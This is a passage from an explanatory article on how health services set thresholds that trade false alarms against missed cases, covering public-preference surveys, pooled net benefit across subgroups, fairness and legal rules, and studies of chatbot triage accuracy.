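Someone with a fixed exchange rate would accept five times as much overdiagnosis to prevent five times as many deaths. The median answer only about doubled, so the amount of overdiagnosis accepted per death prevented fell by more than half. Respondents did take the benefit into account, but a health service that derived an exchange rate from one scenario would have the wrong rate for the other.

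Respondents also differed widely around these medians. Between 4% and 7% would accept no overdiagnosis, while 7% to 14% would accept it for all 1,000 people screened. Respondents aged 50 or over, who are closer to the age at which screening usually starts, accepted less overdiagnosis than younger ones. Those with a degree accepted more than those without, but only when screening prevented five deaths. Having had cancer made no significant difference.

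How researchers ask the question can matter more than any of these characteristics. An earlier online survey found a median of one overdiagnosed person per life saved. It offered seven answers, most of them low, and allowed no more than 100 overdiagnosed people per 1,000. Van den Bruel and colleagues let people enter any number up to 1,000. They think this difference may explain why their medians were over 100 times higher.

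Choice experiments estimate how much each outcome influences people's choices, without asking them for a number. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose repeatedly between two imaginary screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in how many deaths and cancers they prevented and how many false positives, missed cancers and overdiagnoses they led to.

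Dennison and colleagues' published estimates imply that participants treated one missed cancer as about as bad as 10 false positives, and one death as about as bad as 130 to 150. The figure of 10 would be higher in a clinic, because a missed cancer can also lead to death, which the experiment counted separately. Participants treated an overdiagnosis as only about as bad as three to five false positives, although it usually means unneeded cancer treatment. The researchers suspect that some participants didn't understand overdiagnosis.

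Only about a quarter of participants clearly weighed benefits against harms. About two-thirds strongly preferred screening, and the researchers' calculations suggest that most of them would choose it even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. The members of the public who helped design the survey had recommended leaving out the harms. Women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, also wanted the software set to catch as many cancers as possible, even if false alarms worried more women.

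Such surveys can help a health service rule out thresholds that almost nobody would accept, and they show how much people differ. But the service can't take a threshold directly from the answers. If people want a test that does no good, no exchange rate describes their preference, and offering the test would harm them.

### What doctors and insurers have at stake

Doctors know more than most patients about the consequences of each error, but they also have a personal stake, since patients are more likely to sue over a missed cancer than an unneeded test. Russell describes a similar pressure in criminal justice, where officials may prefer to intervene too often because many people each bear a small part of the burden, whereas a single failure to intervene can upset a whole community.

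In the earlier drug example, if fear of blame makes a missed case seem three times as bad to the doctor, the exchange rate rises from 19 to 57 and the threshold falls from 5% to about 1.7%. In the two-group example, the doctor would then treat all 1,200 people with a 2% risk, even though each of them can expect more harm than good from the drug.

An insurer pays for some of the consequences of each error but not for others. In the claims that Ong and Mandl studied, a false-positive mammogram led to an average of $852 in follow-up care. If a missed breast cancer added $40,000 to the cost of treatment, an insurer counting only these bills would accept about 47 false positives to avoid one missed cancer. If half the women switched insurers before the extra bills arrived, it would accept only about 23. Neither number includes the women's worry or the years of life they might lose, and a missed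 cancer that killed quickly could even save the insurer money.

A national health service can't pass a patient's later bills to a competitor, so it has more reason to count them. It may still overlook lost wages, travel and the time relatives spend giving care. The UTICalc analysis left these out because it counted only medical bills.

Doctors and insurers can supply much of the evidence needed to set a threshold, but their own gains and losses shouldn't influence the judgment of how bad an error is for the patient. If a hospital publishes its exchange rate and the reasons for it, people can more easily detect that influence.

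### When the same threshold hides different stakes

Even if everyone agrees on a threshold, an error can matter more to one group than to another. The threshold depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, and two groups can have the same ratio even if both harm and benefit are larger in one of them. Wang and colleagues show that adding up net benefit across such groups can favour a strategy that leaves patients worse off overall.

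In their example, each group has 100,000 people, half of whom have a disease. Quality of life ranges up to 100.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life, ill and treated | 94 | 79 |
| Quality of life, ill and untreated | 34 | 34 |
| Quality of life, healthy and treated | 96 | 97 |
| Quality of life, healthy and untreated | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit of treating an ill person | 60 | 45 |
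| Harm of treating a healthy person | 4 | 3 |
| False positives as bad as one missed case | 15 | 15 |
| Threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The model flags 90% of ill people in group 1 and 98% in group 2. It leaves 98% of healthy people unflagged in both groups. For the two groups combined, the model's net benefit is 0.4693, compared with 0.4667 for treating everyone, so a hospital that looked only at the pooled figures would use the model.

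Directly counting quality of life gives the opposite answer. Compared with treating everyone, using the model leaves some ill people untreated but spares many healthy people the side effects.

| Effect of using the model instead of treating everyone | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people left untreated | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Points lost by those people | 300,000 | 45,000 | 345,000 |
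| Healthy people spared treatment | 49,000 | 49,000 | 98,000 |
| Points gained by those people | 196,000 | 147,000 | 343,000 |
| Overall change in points | −104,000 | +102,000 | −2,000 |
| Change in net benefit | −0.0173 | +0.0227 | +0.0027 |

Adding the two groups' average quality of life gives 182.98 with the model and 183 with treatment for everyone, so the model does slightly more harm than good.

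To see why the two measures disagree, recall that net benefit counts in units of one true positive. If a is the utility of a true positive and c that of a missed case, then within any one group:

change in average utility = (a − c) × change in net benefit

One unit of net benefit is worth 60 points in group 1 but only 45 in group 2. Averaging net benefit across the groups treats these units as equal, much like adding American and Canadian dollars without converting them. The correct calculation multiplies each group's change by its own value of a − c before adding:

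change in total utility = n₁ × (a₁ − c₁) × change in net benefit₁ + n₂ × (a₂ − c₂) × change in net benefit₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. When the groups are the same size, the answer reverses if the ratio of their benefits from treatment exceeds the ratio of their changes in net benefit. In this example, the first ratio is 60/45 = 1.33 and the second is 0.0227/0.0173 = 1.31, so the answer barely reverses.

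The two measures can disagree only if the model beats the alternative in one group and loses to it in the other. The hospital would then do better by treating everyone in group 1 and using the model in group 2 than by using either strategy in both groups. That would raise the sum of the averages to 184.02.

The example also depends on a badly calibrated model. In group 1, about 9% of the unflagged people are ill (5,000 of 54,000). Their average risk is above the 6.25% threshold, so many of them should have been flagged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a model's predicted risks would normally remove this kind of conflict, but a hospital that buys a model may not have the data to correct it.

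They then apply their method to SCORE2, the European model of cardiovascular risk, with a threshold of 3% for starting a drug to lower cholesterol. Compared with treating everyone, SCORE2 had a net benefit about 16 per 10,000 lower in men and 35 per 10,000 higher in women. The pooled result favoured SCORE2. Trials suggest that the drugs reduce major cardiovascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, so a true positive is worth about 1.9 times as much in men. The pooled result still favours SCORE2 at that ratio and would reverse only above about 2.2. However, a reduction in women below 13%, close to the estimated 15%, would be enough to reverse it. The researchers chose the 3% threshold to illustrate the problem and don't offer the result as clinical advice.

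As Wang and colleagues report, Vickers, who helped invent net benefit, and two co-authors argued in 2017 that drawing different conclusions for different subgroups should require compelling evidence. They recommended judging a model on the whole population first because data on subgroups are often sparse. This is sensible advice for a hospital with 20 cases in a group, where chance alone could make the model look harmful.

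Wang and colleagues reply that differences between groups matter more here than in an ordinary drug trial. A drug's average effect is still a correct average if the drug works better in men than in women, but pooled net benefit may favor the wrong strategy if a true positive is worth more in men. They suggest first checking whether the model helps in some groups and does worse than the alternative in others. If it helps in every group, different stakes can't reverse the pooled result, so the hospital doesn't need to measure them. This leaves far fewer cases that would need the compelling evidence Vickers wants.

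### Thresholds for groups and for individuals

There are good medical reasons to use a different threshold for some groups. Antibiotics are more dangerous for frail older patients, for example, so a doctor might reasonably prescribe them only at a higher risk of infection. But these patients may also be more likely to die of an untreated infection, which would lower the threshold. Someone has to estimate both effects, because a rule based only on side effects could deny older people treatment they need.

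Researchers who give groups different thresholds also have to calculate net benefit separately for each group. Wang and colleagues cite a warning against reading each group's result from a decision curve for the whole population. That curve combines groups with different rates of disease, so its value at a 10% threshold may be wrong for the group that uses that threshold.

Preferences are a weaker reason for group thresholds, because people within a group differ so much. In the survey by Van den Bruel and colleagues, about a fifth of respondents would accept no more than 30 overdiagnosed people per 1,000, while an eighth to a fifth, depending on the scenario, would accept 800 or more. A threshold based on the average preference of older people would be wrong for many of them.

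Asking each patient is better when there is time. Suppose two people each have a 4% risk, and the drug would do either of them 19 units of good if they have the disease. One would suffer 1 unit of harm from the side effects, so her threshold is 5% and she should decline. The other minds the side effects half as much, so his threshold is about 2.6% and he should accept. Neither gets worse care, though they make different choices at the same risk. *Epistemic Risks in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes US prostate screening recommendations that similarly aim, out of respect for patients' autonomy, to let each man weigh the benefits and harms by his own values.

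Letting each patient set their own threshold doesn't always work. A patient with sepsis may be too ill to discuss probabilities, and a hospital has to choose an alert threshold before it knows who will be admitted. When a treatment is scarce, giving it to one patient because they set a low threshold can leave another without it.

A patient's choice may also reflect circumstances that a health service should change. If a woman declines a follow-up scan because she can't afford it, her decision doesn't show how bad she thinks it would be to miss a cancer. If a model were trained to treat that decision as her preference and stopped offering her scans, she wouldn't be offered one even when she could afford it. The same could happen to people who refuse treatment because doctors have treated them badly before.

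Thresholds that differ by race also raise legal problems. Russell notes that the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution requires government bodies to treat people in the same situation in the same way. A public hospital that set a higher risk threshold for patients of one race than for others would therefore invite a legal challenge, even if it meant to equalise error rates.

In 2024 the US health department also issued a rule prohibiting discrimination through patient care decision support tools, which include risk calculators. The rule required health care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. It did not ban these inputs outright or specify how hospitals should balance false alarms against missed cases.

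The US Food and Drug Administration addressed the two errors more directly in its 2019 guidance on the benefits and risks of new medical devices. For diagnostic devices, the agency asks reviewers to consider what happens to patients after false positive and false negative results. Reviewers may also consider how much risk patients are willing to accept. But the guidance gives no exchange rate, and it covers devices that need full approval or are the first of their kind. Most AI devices reach the US market by another route, in which the company shows that its product is similar to an existing one.

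### Chatbots that give triage advice

Millions of people now ask chatbots how urgently they need care. A chatbot that sends someone to hospital or tells them to wait applies an exchange rate, which its developer seldom states. Advice with four levels of urgency has three thresholds, and each can have a different exchange rate. Telling a healthy person to see a doctor within weeks does little harm, but sending them to an emergency department does much more.

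OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

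In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed no doctor (65%), it recommended seeing one, usually within weeks. A general preference for caution can't explain both results, because ChatGPT Health was much less cautious about keeping people out of the emergency department than about leaving them at home.

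All 64 emergency responses were about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% error rate therefore applies to two difficult conditions and isn't an estimate for emergencies in general.

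*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the same cases to six general-purpose models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of responses to emergencies that were not urgent enough depended heavily on the evaluation format.

| Question | Answer | Emergency responses not urgent enough |
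|---|---|---|
| Original structured wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters only | 21% |

In free text, the models typically recommended same-day care, and a trip to the emergency department if a test result was high or symptoms returned. The scoring counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which it marked as an error. A physician who reviewed a small sample thought most of the advice was safe and did not agree that the asthma case clearly required the emergency department.

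Conditional advice of this kind lets the threshold depend on what the patient finds out next, as a doctor on the telephone often would. It works only if the patient can do the test and follows the instructions. The study used single messages, so nobody knows what the patients would have replied. It also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and its results don't prove that the product is safe.

Other researchers have compared models on particular kinds of patient. The table gives results from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression*. Under-triage means advice that is not urgent enough, and over-triage means advice that is too urgent.

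| Patients | Model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression in older people | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

In both studies, the model with the least under-triage also had the least over-triage, so it was probably better at telling urgent cases from the rest. If it had only been more cautious, it would have had more over-triage than the others. The differences in over-triage were small enough to be due to chance. Under-triage was more common in high-risk cases of breathing problems, at 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

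People make triage errors too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses agreed with physicians about the urgency of 53% of children's cases, compared with 76% for ChatGPT 4o and 47% for Grok 3. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools that patients and clinics have used in practice, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. None of the reviewed studies reported serious harm caused by the tools, but in one, 60% of people who got overly urgent advice intended to follow it.

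There is less evidence on whether chatbots treat patients differently according to their background. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The true rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so the study can't rule out a serious bias. In one version of the ketoacidosis case, the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 8 responses for Black patients and 1 of 8 for white patients, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The researchers note that earlier work found effects of race and sex in general-purpose models.

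Other people's opinions of the symptoms had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 3% of responses when nobody commented on the symptoms and in 13% when friends or family played them down. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care. Patients whose relatives tend to dismiss their pain could therefore get different advice than patients with the same illness and more sympathetic families.

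A chatbot's exchange rate can't be worked out from these error rates, because they also depend on which cases the researchers chose and how well the chatbot understood them. To estimate it, researchers could write a series of cases in which the risk of an emergency rises in small steps, say from 1% to 50%, and find the risk at which the chatbot starts recommending the emergency department. Repeating the series with patients of different races, sexes and ages would show whether the chatbot uses the same threshold for everyone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also want future tests to let chatbots ask questions and receive scripted answers before giving advice.
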